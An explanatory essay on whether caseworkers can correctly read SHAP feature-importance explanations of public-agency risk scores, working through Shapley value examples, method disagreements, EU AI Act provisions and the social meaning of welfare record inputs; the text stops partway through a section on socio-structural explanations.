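# Explaining feature-importance results to frontline decision-makers: can caseworkers recover the social meaning of a model's inputs?

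## What a caseworker sees when a risk score is explained

Public agencies in several countries use statistical models to score the risk that a jobseeker will still be out of work in a year, that a child will come to harm at home, or that a benefit claim is fraudulent. An official sees the score and decides what to do about the person. Some agencies also explain the score to the official with a short list of the facts that pushed it up or down.

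Take a counselor in a public employment office who is registering a newly unemployed man. The screen shows "high risk of long-term unemployment", and under it six entries that raised the risk:

- age group: over 56
- receives a social integration subsidy
- long-term unemployed before
- education: ninth grade
- no personal employment plan
- earlier suspensions of a subsidy

The screen is an illustration, but all six entries are inputs to a real model, which *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) describes. The model ran in six job centers of a European employment agency. In three of them, counselors saw the inputs behind each prediction. For a high-risk prediction, they saw the six that raised the risk most; for a low-risk one, the six that lowered it most; and for a medium one, three of each. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate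 It* (2024), a later paper on the same trial, reports that the counselors also saw the raw probability. They could then keep the model's risk level or override it with their own.

Counselors like these and the screeners who take calls on a child-abuse hotline are caseworkers in the broad sense of frontline officials who decide individual cases.

### What the score predicts

A risk model is a rule that turns facts about a person into an estimate of how likely some outcome is. A training procedure produces the rule by adjusting it until its estimates fit the known outcomes of past cases reasonably well. The employment agency's model came from XGBoost, a software library that builds a long series of small decision trees and adds up their results.

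This model used ninety-five facts, called inputs or features. Eighty-nine described the jobseeker (demographics, work history, and the agency's earlier interventions) and six described the job center, so part of a jobseeker's score could come from the office where they registered.

The outcome deserves as much attention as the inputs, because the score estimates only that outcome. In the trial, long-term unemployment meant being involuntarily unemployed for twelve months or more. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* (2024), which uses records of people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003, defines it as twelve months of continuous unemployment from the start of a labor-market program, or from a stand-in date for people who joined none. Someone who entered a program in month five and found work in month sixteen was unemployed for well over a year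 but does not count as long-term unemployed in the Swiss data. Two agencies could therefore both display "high risk of long-term unemployment" while predicting somewhat different outcomes.

In child welfare, the label differs more from the event it stands for. Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani (2022), in *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions*, warn that the events these models predict are not "static, objective phenomena". Heavy policing in a neighborhood may lead to more hotline calls and investigations, even if abuse is no more common there than in a neighborhood where nobody calls. Legal definitions of neglect change, and some states allow agencies to expunge records. A model trained on such data predicts what the system will record about a child, which only partly overlaps with what will happen to the child.

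A caseworker also can't tell from a high score whether help would work. Wan and colleagues point to marketing research that found the customers most likely to leave were the wrong ones to target with offers. The same could be true of training courses.

### What the explanation measures

An attribution is a number that measures how far one input moved one person's score from a reference score, or baseline, which is usually the average over a population. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average score is 30 and this man's is 70. The attributions of all ninety-five inputs add up to the forty-point difference. His age group might add nine points, for example, and a recent work contract might subtract four. The agency's software used SHAP, a popular family of methods that uses a rule from game theory to divide a total among its contributors.

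The counselor sees much less than that full account. For a high-risk case, the display shows only the six inputs that raised the man's score the most. It omits every input that lowered his score, so the counselor can't tell from the screen whether a jobseeker has any strong points in his record.

Caseworkers can also easily overlook the baseline. "Raised the risk" means the input raised the score above the average over the training records. Wan and colleagues note that this average need not match any person a decision-maker could meet or even imagine. A counselor who works mostly with older industrial workers will probably compare the man with them, and his age may be unremarkable in that group.

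### Three questions behind one entry

Look again at the entry "age group: over 56". A counselor could take it as the answer to any of three questions.

She could read the attribution as a statement about what the model did with this input. Read that way, it does show, with technical caveats about overlapping inputs, that the man's score is above the average partly because of that entry in his record.

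She could also read the attribution as a claim about how being over 56 relates to long unemployment in the real world. The attribution doesn't explain that relationship. Employers may turn older applicants away. Older jobseekers may come more often from shrinking industries, in which case age itself has little effect. Or some people in the training records may have stayed on the register while waiting for their pensions. Any of these would produce the same text on the screen, but each calls for a different kind of help, or none. Wan and colleagues use age as an example when they write that people easily mistake an explanation of the algorithm for an explanation of a real-world process, and conclude that age causes long unemployment.

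Finally, she could ask what the entry means for the man at her desk. The model receives the same value whether he is 58 with an interview on Thursday and a trade that local firms are short of, or 58 and caring for his wife.

The gap is wider for the subsidy, because a subsidy already depends on somebody's rules. To receive one, a person has to be poor enough, know that the payment exists, apply for it and satisfy an official. An input's social meaning is what its value indicates about a person's circumstances, given the rules, institutions and social relations that produced the record. The display gives the variable's name but not its social meaning, which the reader has to supply.

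The hope behind such displays is that a caseworker can work out from what the model did with an input how that input relates to the outcome, and what it means for the person in front of her. She has domain knowledge that the model lacks, from training and experience with people, services and records of this kind. She also knows facts about this particular person, many of which are not inputs to the model. Is this knowledge enough for her to make those inferences?

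There are decent grounds for thinking that caseworkers can recover the social meaning of a model's inputs. A counselor knows what it takes for an office to suspend someone's subsidy, and whether a suspension usually points to a missed appointment or to undeclared work. The data scientist who built the model may not know either of these things.

But domain knowledge is general, while the question about the world is partly about why this entry went with this outcome in one set of records, in those years, alongside ninety-four other inputs. A counselor can't observe this directly, though she can easily think of plausible stories. Wan and colleagues, drawing on psychological research, write that people impose a causal structure on data and favor a few strong causes. A counselor who already thinks that subsidy recipients lose the habit of work will take "social integration subsidy" on the list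 as confirmation. Another, who knows from her files that the subsidy often goes to people with untreated illness, will take the same entry as support for her own view. An observer would find it hard to tell whether either counselor had recovered the input's meaning or supplied one. The useful test is whether the caseworker would notice if the obvious story were false.

Caseworkers also vary greatly in how much they know about a case. Chor and colleagues observe that a child welfare agency knows least about a child at the hotline and investigation stages, when it decides whether to investigate and whether to seek the child's removal. A hotline screener may have one phone call and a database, while an employment counselor can ask the man about the subsidy directly. If caseworkers can fill the gap at all, the counselor should be able to do so more easily than the screener.

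### Models that need no separate explanation

No counselor could trace a man's score through all the trees of an XGBoost model. SHAP therefore supplies a post-hoc explanation, which software computes after the model is trained. The alternative is an interpretable model, whose structure shows how each input enters the score. In *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022) give linear regression, decision trees and rule lists as examples, because the reader can inspect the formula, the tree diagram or the rules. Models of these types can still be hard to understand. Bell et al. note that a decision tree with 1,000 nodes is far harder to understand than one with three or five.

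The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that post-hoc explanations are unreliable for high-stakes decisions about individuals. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026) cites her argument but defends using SHAP to screen policy options over whole areas, and even there it treats an input's importance as predictive rather than causal. Rudin's objection applies directly to the counselor's screen, because the screen concerns one person and the decision can matter a good deal to him.

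Bell and colleagues add that many post-hoc methods are at best approximations and can be deliberately manipulated. They also point to growing evidence that developers lose little or no accuracy by choosing a transparent model instead. The criticism about approximation may not fully apply here, because SHAP values can be computed exactly for XGBoost models. But even with exact values, a list of six feature names cannot fully show how a model combines ninety-five inputs.

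An agency that can build an interpretable model as accurate as its current one should probably do so, but this would help the caseworker with only part of her problem. If the agency replaced its model with a table of points, with four for being over 56 and three for the subsidy, she could check every step of the calculation. She would know no more than before about why older jobseekers stayed unemployed, or whether the reason applies to this man.

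### Why agencies explain scores, and to whom

Some reasons for explaining a score have little to do with helping the caseworker understand a case. Chor and colleagues want transparent models so that child welfare agencies are accountable to families and the public, and so that others can criticize and improve the models. They cite Illinois, where an outside firm's proprietary model was meant to identify investigated children at risk of death or serious injury within two years. The model classed too many children as high-risk and missed others who suffered severe harm, and the state discontinued it. This is a good argument for letting outsiders check a model's error rates, but a weaker one for showing a list of inputs to a hotline worker, who sees one call at a time and can't see the errors across thousands.

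Bell and colleagues describe how Portugal's national employment agency, the IEFP, shows counselors the main SHAP factors behind a jobseeker's risk level to support them in assigning people to retraining, résumé help or job-search courses. They say the factors are meant to help counselors understand why a person was placed in a risk category and what could lower a high-risk person's chances of staying unemployed. SHAP is a reasonable tool for the first purpose, but the second requires knowing what causes people to stay unemployed. If the lack of a personal employment plan is listed as a factor, getting the jobseeker to sign one will remove that entry from the screen and may lower the score, but it will shorten unemployment only if the plan helps the person find work.

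The person being scored also needs an explanation in order to have what the technical literature calls recourse, the ability to act against an outcome by contesting it or by changing what led to it. According to Bell and colleagues, the developers in Portugal designed explanations for practitioners, policymakers and counselors, and did not consider the jobseekers. A jobseeker might want to contest a low score, since it can mean less help. Some explanations that inform a counselor are useless to the jobseeker because he can't act on them, as when the reason for the score is his age.

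### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act treats the two needs in separate articles. Article 14 deals with the people who oversee high-risk systems, which include some used in public benefits. Paragraph 4, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page (consolidated as of July 27, 2026), requires that the system be provided to its user in a way that enables overseers "to correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias), and disregard or override that output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

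The article does not mention attributions or specify what counts as a correct interpretation. On a narrow reading, a counselor interprets the output correctly if she knows that the score is a probability of a certain recorded outcome and that the six entries describe the model's calculation. On a more demanding reading, she must judge how far to rely on the score for this man, which involves the questions about the world and the person. The duty to let her override the system makes little sense unless she can make at least part of that judgment. On either reading, the obligation is to enable correct interpretation, and only evidence about caseworkers can show whether a given display does so.

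Article 86 lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of such a system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of a decision based on its output, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The decision must have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organization that campaigned for this right, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The agency that uses the system must provide the explanation. If a caseworker supplies the reasons and has misread an attribution, the mistake may go out in the letter.

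The two articles also take effect on different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, such as welfare agencies, must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Article 86 was not postponed, and the general starting date under *Article 113* is August 2, 2026. It is unclear how a person can rely on Article 86 before the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

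It is also uncertain which caseworkers' tools the Act will cover. The high-risk examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page include a system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit and one that flags possible fraud for a case handler to investigate. These examples accompany the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which it released as a draft for consultation until July 23, 2026. None of the essential-services examples describes a tool that sorts jobseekers by risk so that a counselor can decide how much help to offer.

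## What a Shapley value says about an input, and what it leaves open

A counselor can interpret the entry "social integration subsidy" correctly only if the number attached to it has a definite meaning. SHAP uses a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players who contributed unequally to it. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between one person's score and the baseline.

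### The formula

Imagine revealing a jobseeker's inputs one at a time and noting how far the expected score moves at each step. The size of a step depends on which inputs came earlier, so the rule averages over every possible order. The formula appears in several equivalent forms, and a common one is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs already revealed, and |S| is its size. The sum runs over every set that leaves out input i, including the empty one. The value function v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is the change in that expected score when input i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. In the factorial notation used there, 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

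Whatever the order, the steps lead from the baseline to the person's score with nothing left over. The averages must then do the same, which gives the additivity property:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = score − baseline

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list three conditions. Two inputs that contribute equally to every set get equal shares, an input that never changes v gets zero, and if one game is the sum of two others, each input's share in it is the sum of its shares in those two. This rule is the only way of dividing the total that meets all three.

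With ninety-five inputs, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ sets to consider. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, notes that exact computation is intractable in general, although special algorithms can compute exact values for particular kinds of model and one specific form of v. So the exact values available for an XGBoost model are exact for one choice of v, which somebody still has to make.

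### One model, two correct screens

A model can't produce a score with some of its inputs missing, so to calculate v(S), the software has to fill in the inputs it has not yet revealed. There are two main ways to do this. The interventional method draws the missing values from the whole population, which breaks any correlation between the missing and revealed inputs. The conditional method draws them from people who share the revealed values, which keeps the correlation.

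In an invented example, an agency's file records whether a jobseeker receives the subsidy (A = 1 if he does) and whether he is a foreign national (N = 1 if he is). The model computes risk as 0.2 + 0.4A and does not use N. One jobseeker in five receives the subsidy, one in four is a foreign national, and half of the foreign nationals receive the subsidy.

The man at the desk is a foreign national who receives it. His score is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.60. The baseline is the average score, 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.28. That leaves 0.32 to divide between the two inputs, and the division depends on these expected scores:

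| Inputs revealed | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| subsidy only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| nationality only | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The methods differ only in the row for nationality alone. The interventional method sets nationality to "foreign" and draws the subsidy value from all jobseekers, of whom 20 percent receive the subsidy, so the expected score stays at 0.28. The conditional method draws the value from foreign nationals, of whom half receive the subsidy, so the expected score rises to 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40.

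Two inputs can come in two orders, and each order counts for half. In each line below, the first term is the step when the input comes first, and the second term is the step when it comes second.

Interventional method:

- subsidy: ½ × (0.60 − 0.28) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.28) = 0.32
- nationality: ½ × (0.28 − 0.28) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.60) = 0

Conditional method:

- subsidy: ½ × (0.60 − 0.28) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.26
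- nationality: ½ × (0.40 − 0.28) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.60) = 0.06

A caseworker who sees only "subsidy +0.32" will conclude that the man's nationality played no part in his score, which is true of the formula. But if she also concludes that the model treats foreign and native jobseekers alike, she will miss that foreign nationals have an average score of 0.40 and everyone else 0.24. The averages differ because only one in ten of the others receives the subsidy.

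If the screen shows "subsidy +0.26, foreign nationality +0.06", she will probably conclude that the model raises the man's score because he is foreign, and she might lower his risk level to compensate. But if she changed the nationality in his file, the score would stay at 0.60. A foreign national who does not receive the subsidy scores 0.20, the lowest score this model can produce, yet his conditional screen still shows +0.06 for nationality, along with −0.14 for the subsidy.

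### Which question the number answers

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, built a very similar example, in which the conditional method assigns importance to an input that the function never uses. They concluded that the interventional method is the right one because the goal is to explain how an algorithm turns inputs into an output. When they call the inputs causes, they mean causes of the computer's output, not of anything outside the computer.

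Kumar and colleagues argue that each method avoids the other's problem but has its own. The conditional method needs an estimate of how every subset of inputs relates to the rest, and its results can change depending on which inputs are included. The interventional method avoids this but scores people who could not exist. In *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues (2021) ran into that problem with a model that estimates household poverty for social programs. In a household survey, minors skip the questions about work. If the software changes a person's age and leaves the other answers alone, it may produce a child with a job, a kind of case the model was never trained on. The model's prediction for that child still enters the attribution of a real person. Kumar and colleagues also describe how a developer can exploit this by building a model that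 discriminates on real records but not on impossible ones, so that its explanations look fair.

The choice of baseline is open in the same way. The subsidy's attribution is 0.32 when the comparison group is all jobseekers. The interventional attribution is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.20 when the group is foreign nationals only, half of whom receive the subsidy, and zero when it is other recipients. Kumar and colleagues read a set of Shapley values as an answer to "why this score rather than the average score?" In the example every jobseeker scores either 0.20 or 0.60, so the man's explanation compares him with an average of 0.28, which no jobseeker scores.

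The best defence of Shapley values is *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), a direct reply to this critique by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including one of SHAP's creators. They argue that the two methods answer different questions and that each is sound for its own question. To show where the interventional method is better, they trained a model of loan default and replaced each applicant's top-ranked inputs with average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. For the conditional method, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. The conditional ranking recovered more of those genes because it spreads credit over correlated inputs that the model happened not to use. They add that crediting inputs a model never reads can reveal that the model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic.

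The reply is right about the subsidy example, where both screens are correct once they are labelled with the method and the baseline. The gene experiment is weaker support for reading attributions as facts about the world. The researchers had set the true answer themselves, as a simple sum, and could check the ranking against it, but an employment office has no such answer.

Readers can't tell from the name "SHAP" which version was computed, either. According to Janzing and colleagues, SHAP's original justification used conditional expectations, but its software often approximated them with interventional ones, and the developers later changed the part that handles trees. Kumar and colleagues list both a conditional and an interventional version for tree models, and note that the conditional tree algorithm can't credit an input that appears nowhere in the trees. That algorithm would therefore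 not reproduce the 0.06 above. Two agencies that both show "SHAP factors" may be showing numbers with different meanings.

### When the file holds the same fact twice

Welfare records contain many overlapping fields. The screen for the man over 56 listed a subsidy, earlier suspensions of a subsidy and earlier long-term unemployment, which will often occur together. In the extreme case, the agency stores the same fact twice. If the file had two identical subsidy fields and the model gave each a weight of 0.2, instead of giving a single field 0.4, every jobseeker's score would stay the same.

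For a simple additive model like this one, Chen and colleagues show that an interventional attribution equals the input's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. Each subsidy field therefore gets 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16. If an unrelated input, such as a short work history, contributes 0.20, it ranks first, ahead of both subsidy fields. With a single subsidy field, it would have ranked second, behind the subsidy's 0.32. Splitting the subsidy across two fields lowers its rank without changing how much it matters to the score.

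The conditional method doesn't preserve the total either. Under the formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive for a duplicated input, each subsidy field gets 0.14 and nationality gets 0.04. The two fields together get 0.28, up from 0.26 for the single field, and nationality loses a third of its credit because of a decision about database design. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) includes a more general proof that exact Shapley values need not behave consistently as one input becomes a copy of another.

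Displaying only the top inputs makes this worse. If the agency had spread the subsidy over eight identical fields, the interventional method would give each field 0.04. Six unrelated inputs at 0.05 each would then fill the counselor's screen, and the subsidy would not appear, even though its total contribution of 0.32 exceeds their combined 0.30. Wan and colleagues raise the same worry about protected characteristics, which can slip down the ranking and look unimportant once a model includes several inputs that depend on them.

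Carrillo and colleagues propose computing importance for groups of related inputs. In the additive example, the interventional attributions of all the subsidy fields add up to the full 0.32. Caseworkers could help a good deal with the grouping, since they know which fields record the same circumstance under different names. But they would have to see every input, and a counselor whose screen shows only six can't group the rest.

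The way even a single input is coded can change its attribution. The screen shows "age group: over 56", so somebody turned an age into a band. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that held the classifier fixed and changed only whether the explanation used exact ages or bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 percent of cases. Depending on the condition, between 45 and 94 percent of cases kept their class but had a large change in the attribution for age.

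### Would a different value have changed the score?

People often want to use an attribution to work out what would happen if the input were different, as Portugal's employment service hopes its counselors will. Kumar and colleagues give an example of how this goes wrong. A model has a single input x, which averages 0 in the population, and the score is 2 − (x − 1)². A person with x = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, so the input's attribution is +2. The positive sign suggests that raising x further would raise his score, but 2 is the maximum, so any change to x would lower it.

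Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the score minus the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each take a single input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

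Suppose a user sees the attribution of one input and wants to know whether raising that input slightly would raise or lower a person's score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any model behavior near this person and any attribution, some model has both. They construct it by keeping the model the same near the person and changing it among the people who make up the baseline until the input has the chosen attribution. A model whose score rises with the input can therefore have the same attribution as one whose score falls, so no rule for reading attributions can be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. If a rule has at least a 70 percent chance of detecting any falling model, it will misjudge some rising models with at least about the same probability.

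This theorem rules out a guaranteed inference from the attribution to the model's behavior when an input changes. Some later papers wrongly describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP satisfies both.

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that attributions work well on ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and changed individual inputs to see how the networks' outputs changed. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Some simpler methods that look only at the model's behavior near the person did much better on several of the tabular datasets, but not reliably.

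It is less clear how much of this applies to a welfare agency's model. The theorem assumes that inputs vary continuously, but many welfare inputs have only two values. It also assumes a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, which excludes linear models. The theorem doesn't strictly cover boosted trees either, because their output changes in steps. None of the experiments used social services data.

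Yes-or-no inputs are not safe, however. Take another invented model, in which the subsidy raises risk by 0.4 for most people but lowers it by 0.1 for those with a personal employment plan:

risk = 0.3 + 0.4 × subsidy − 0.5 × subsidy × plan

One jobseeker in five has the subsidy, one in ten has a plan, and the two are unrelated. The baseline score is 0.37, and a man who has both the subsidy and a plan scores 0.20. If the software reveals the subsidy before the plan, the subsidy raises the expected score by 0.28. If it reveals the plan first, the subsidy then lowers the expected score by 0.08. The subsidy's attribution is the average of these two changes, +0.10. The counselor therefore sees the subsidy listed as raising this man's risk, yet removing it from his record would raise his score from 0.20 to 0.30.

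Running the model again with the subsidy switched off would have shown her this. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend much the same approach, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know about the model and then query it directly. A tool that returns scores within seconds could easily offer a "what if" button for yes-or-no inputs, though the results would still describe only the model.

### Other methods, other models

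Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. SHAP is usually compared with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behavior around one person. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs over the whole dataset but ranked them differently, and LIME's top input, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations visually, reports that methods sometimes disagree even about whether a feature pushes a prediction up or down. When methods agree, the result is less likely to be an artifact of one technique, but their agreement doesn't show that the relationship is causal or even correct.

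Methods can disagree in this way without either being in error. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the mathematics of these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rest on assumptions. They write that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two differing methods is correct, because the methods define importance differently. A user can choose between them only after deciding what she wants to know.

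A different group of critics thinks the usual definition is wrong. They use a logical test of relevance, in which an input is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some set of inputs that fixes the prediction but would not if any of them were removed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant input a positive share and a relevant one zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) keeps Shapley's formula but proposes a different value function, and calls the results corrected SHAP scores. A defender of SHAP can answer that an average change in the expected score was never meant to measure logical sufficiency. But a caseworker who sees an input on a list of reasons may well assume that it was needed for the prediction, and these examples show that it may not have been.

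Even when the explanation method stays the same, two models that make the same prediction can differ in which inputs matter most. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same prediction for the same case, across twenty datasets. In 76.8 percent of these pairs, the models' top three inputs under SHAP differed by at least one, and in 8 percent they had none in common. Sex could be among the top three for one model but not for the other. SHAP gave identical results each time the researchers reran it on the same tree model, so the differences came from the models themselves. Even if each explanation describes its own model accurately, what a counselor takes for a fact about jobseekers may depend on which of two equally good models her agency bought.

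Retraining the same kind of model may be enough to cause this. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report that changing the random seed made the ranking of inputs unstable in 68 percent of 77 public datasets, and that two interchangeable, correlated inputs are equally likely to rank higher. They suggest averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, concerns importance over a whole dataset rather than for one person, and is among those that misdescribe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. The basic mechanism is still plausible, because when two fields carry nearly the same information, little in the training procedure favors one over the other.

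### Adding causal knowledge

Much of the trouble comes from correlated inputs, so some researchers have tried to build in knowledge of why the inputs are correlated. Kumar and colleagues describe asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the first subsidy example, suppose that foreign nationality affects whether a person receives the subsidy, for instance because employers reject foreign applicants, who then run out of savings. Nationality must then come first, so it gets 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.12, and the subsidy gets the remaining 0.20.

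*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a method that keeps all the orders but calculates what would follow from setting an input to a given value, including the effects on other inputs. It separates an input's direct effect on the score from its effect through other inputs. If nationality affects receipt of the subsidy and nothing else links them, nationality gets 0.06, all of it indirect, and the subsidy gets 0.26. If the two are linked only through a third circumstance, such as having arrived recently, setting nationality changes no other input, so nationality gets 0 and the subsidy gets 0.32.

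The same man, with the same model and data, can thus have a nationality attribution of 0, 0.06 or 0.12, depending on the method and on an assumption about society. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a serious limitation. It is also the most natural point in the procedure for caseworkers to contribute their expertise, because they may know how people come to be on the subsidy. They would have to do so while the developers were designing the explanation, since they can't add a causal assumption to a finished number. Philosophers also dispute whether a category such as nationality can be a cause in the required sense. And even a good causal account of the inputs would not explain why subsidy recipients stayed unemployed.

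### What no caseworker could work out from the screen

Go back to the screen with "subsidy +0.26, foreign nationality +0.06", a score of 0.60 and a baseline of 0.28. It came from a model that never reads nationality, explained with the conditional method. Now consider a different model, which does read it:

risk = 0.195 + 0.325A + 0.08N

This model also gives the same man a risk of 0.60, and its average over the same population is also 0.28. The interventional method assigns 0.325 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.26 to the subsidy and 0.08 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.06 to nationality. The two agencies' screens are therefore identical, even though only one agency uses nationality, adding 0.08 to a person's risk for being foreign.

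Thirty years of experience in employment offices would not help a counselor tell these agencies apart. She may know exactly why foreign clients end up on the subsidy, but that knowledge is consistent with both screens. She needs to know which method the software used, see the formula, or change the nationality field and rerun the model.

For the same reason, the caseworker can't know which population supplied the baseline, which overlapping fields shared the credit for one circumstance, or what fell below the cutoff unless the agency tells her. She also can't know whether an entry would keep its sign if this man's value for that input changed, or whether another equally accurate model would have produced different entries. In the records of the employment trial, Wan and colleagues have only +1, −1 or a blank for each input, so the relative size of the six contributions is missing too.

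An agency could supply most of this with little effort. It could state the method and the baseline in a line of text, show one total for related fields, and provide a "what if" function that shows how the model responds to a change. The defence by Chen and colleagues would then hold for the counselor as well as the developer, because she would know what each number measures about the model.

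## What gives an input its social meaning

An agency could label every number on the counselor's screen with its method and baseline, and she would still have to work out what the entries mean. "Earlier suspensions of a subsidy" is a useful entry to examine, because a suspension exists only if an official imposes one. Suppose the file stores it as a count, "number of benefit suspensions", and five invented jobseekers each have a count of 1:

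- One forgot an appointment.
- One was in hospital on the day of his appointment and didn't call.
- One worked in a warehouse for three weeks and reported the job late.
- One never got the letter, because a clerk had not entered his new address.
- One arrived twenty minutes late at an office that suspends people for lateness. The office in the next town would have given him another appointment.

If their other inputs match, the model gives all five men the same score, and SHAP gives the suspension the same attribution each time. But the warehouse job is a sign that employers will hire the man, the hospital stay may be a reason they won't, and the counselor learns nothing about the man from the clerk's mistake.

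### The rule, the circumstances and the structure

The count's social meaning has three layers. One is the rule that created the record: which events lead to a suspension, how strictly an office applies the regulation, and whether anyone deletes the entry after a successful appeal. In the warehouse case, the rule counted three weeks of work against the man, though another agency might have recorded them as employment.

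An input's social meaning also depends on the person's circumstances, such as an illness or a job. These circumstances matter most for deciding what help to offer, but most of them were never recorded in the database.

The last layer is the social structure that makes the record more common in some groups than in others. People who often move house miss letters, people who read the official language poorly misunderstand them, and people who depend on two buses a day arrive late. The philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of social structure includes institutional rules, everyday routines, resources and physical things such as roads, so it also covers the bus timetable.

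A counselor can be right about one layer and still be wrong about another. If the man tells her that he missed his appointment because the bus didn't come, she knows his circumstances. But if she concludes that suspensions in general are a sign of poor transport, she is making a claim about the structure that a single case can't support.

### What the number measures

Social scientists have terms for the gap between a record and what people take it to show. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a construct, an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, from its operationalization, the procedure for measuring it from observable facts. For example, a researcher might operationalize socioeconomic status as income, which would understate the status of an artist with a large fortune and small earnings. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people attribute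 to unfair algorithms come from mismatches between a construct and its operationalization.

Jacobs and Wallach take one example from Universal Credit, a British benefit system that Human Rights Watch had reported on. The system measured a claimant's monthly income over a one-month window that began when the person submitted a claim. If someone earned £1,000 a month and was paid on March 30 and April 29, both payments could fall into one window. The system would then record a monthly income of £2,000 and reduce the benefit. They note that the developers might have caught this by checking whether a claimant's measured income stayed the same whatever day the window opened.

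It is harder to say what construct a count of suspensions measures. The developer never had to choose one, because the count only has to help with prediction. The counselor, though, will probably read the count as a measure of something, perhaps poor cooperation or hardship. The forgotten appointment fits poor cooperation and the hospital stay fits hardship, but the clerk's mistake fits neither.

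Jacobs and Wallach describe several tests of whether a measurement captures its construct. The weakest is face validity, which is only a judgment of whether the measurements look plausible. A counselor applies this test when she finds it sensible that suspensions raise the risk. Jacobs and Wallach consider the test necessary but too subjective to rely on alone. Most of the other tests require many cases. To find out whether the number of suspensions measures cooperation, an analyst would have to compare it with a better measure of cooperation across many jobseekers and also check whether it tracks something else, such as illness or the strictness of the office.

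Even a good measure of cooperation would not explain why uncooperative people stayed unemployed. The philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the term link uncertainty for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is used to understand. She argues that this limits what people can learn about the world from a model more than its complexity does. By her standard, a model that detects skin cancer in photographs does fairly well, because doctors already know much about how the look of a lesion relates to the disease, while a model meant to detect sexual orientation from faces does badly. A simpler model would not reduce the link uncertainty about suspensions.

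Radford and Joseph (2020), in *Theory In, Theory Out*, similarly distinguish what a model learned from what in the social world led it to learn that. They warn that people who try to explain the social cause by looking only at the model's behavior will produce "folk theory", an account that appeals to common sense and reinforces existing myths.

### Explanations that start outside the model

Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, propose socio-structural explanations for these cases. These explain a score by the social structure in which people built and used the model, whereas existing methods explain it by how the model works, either for one person or on average.

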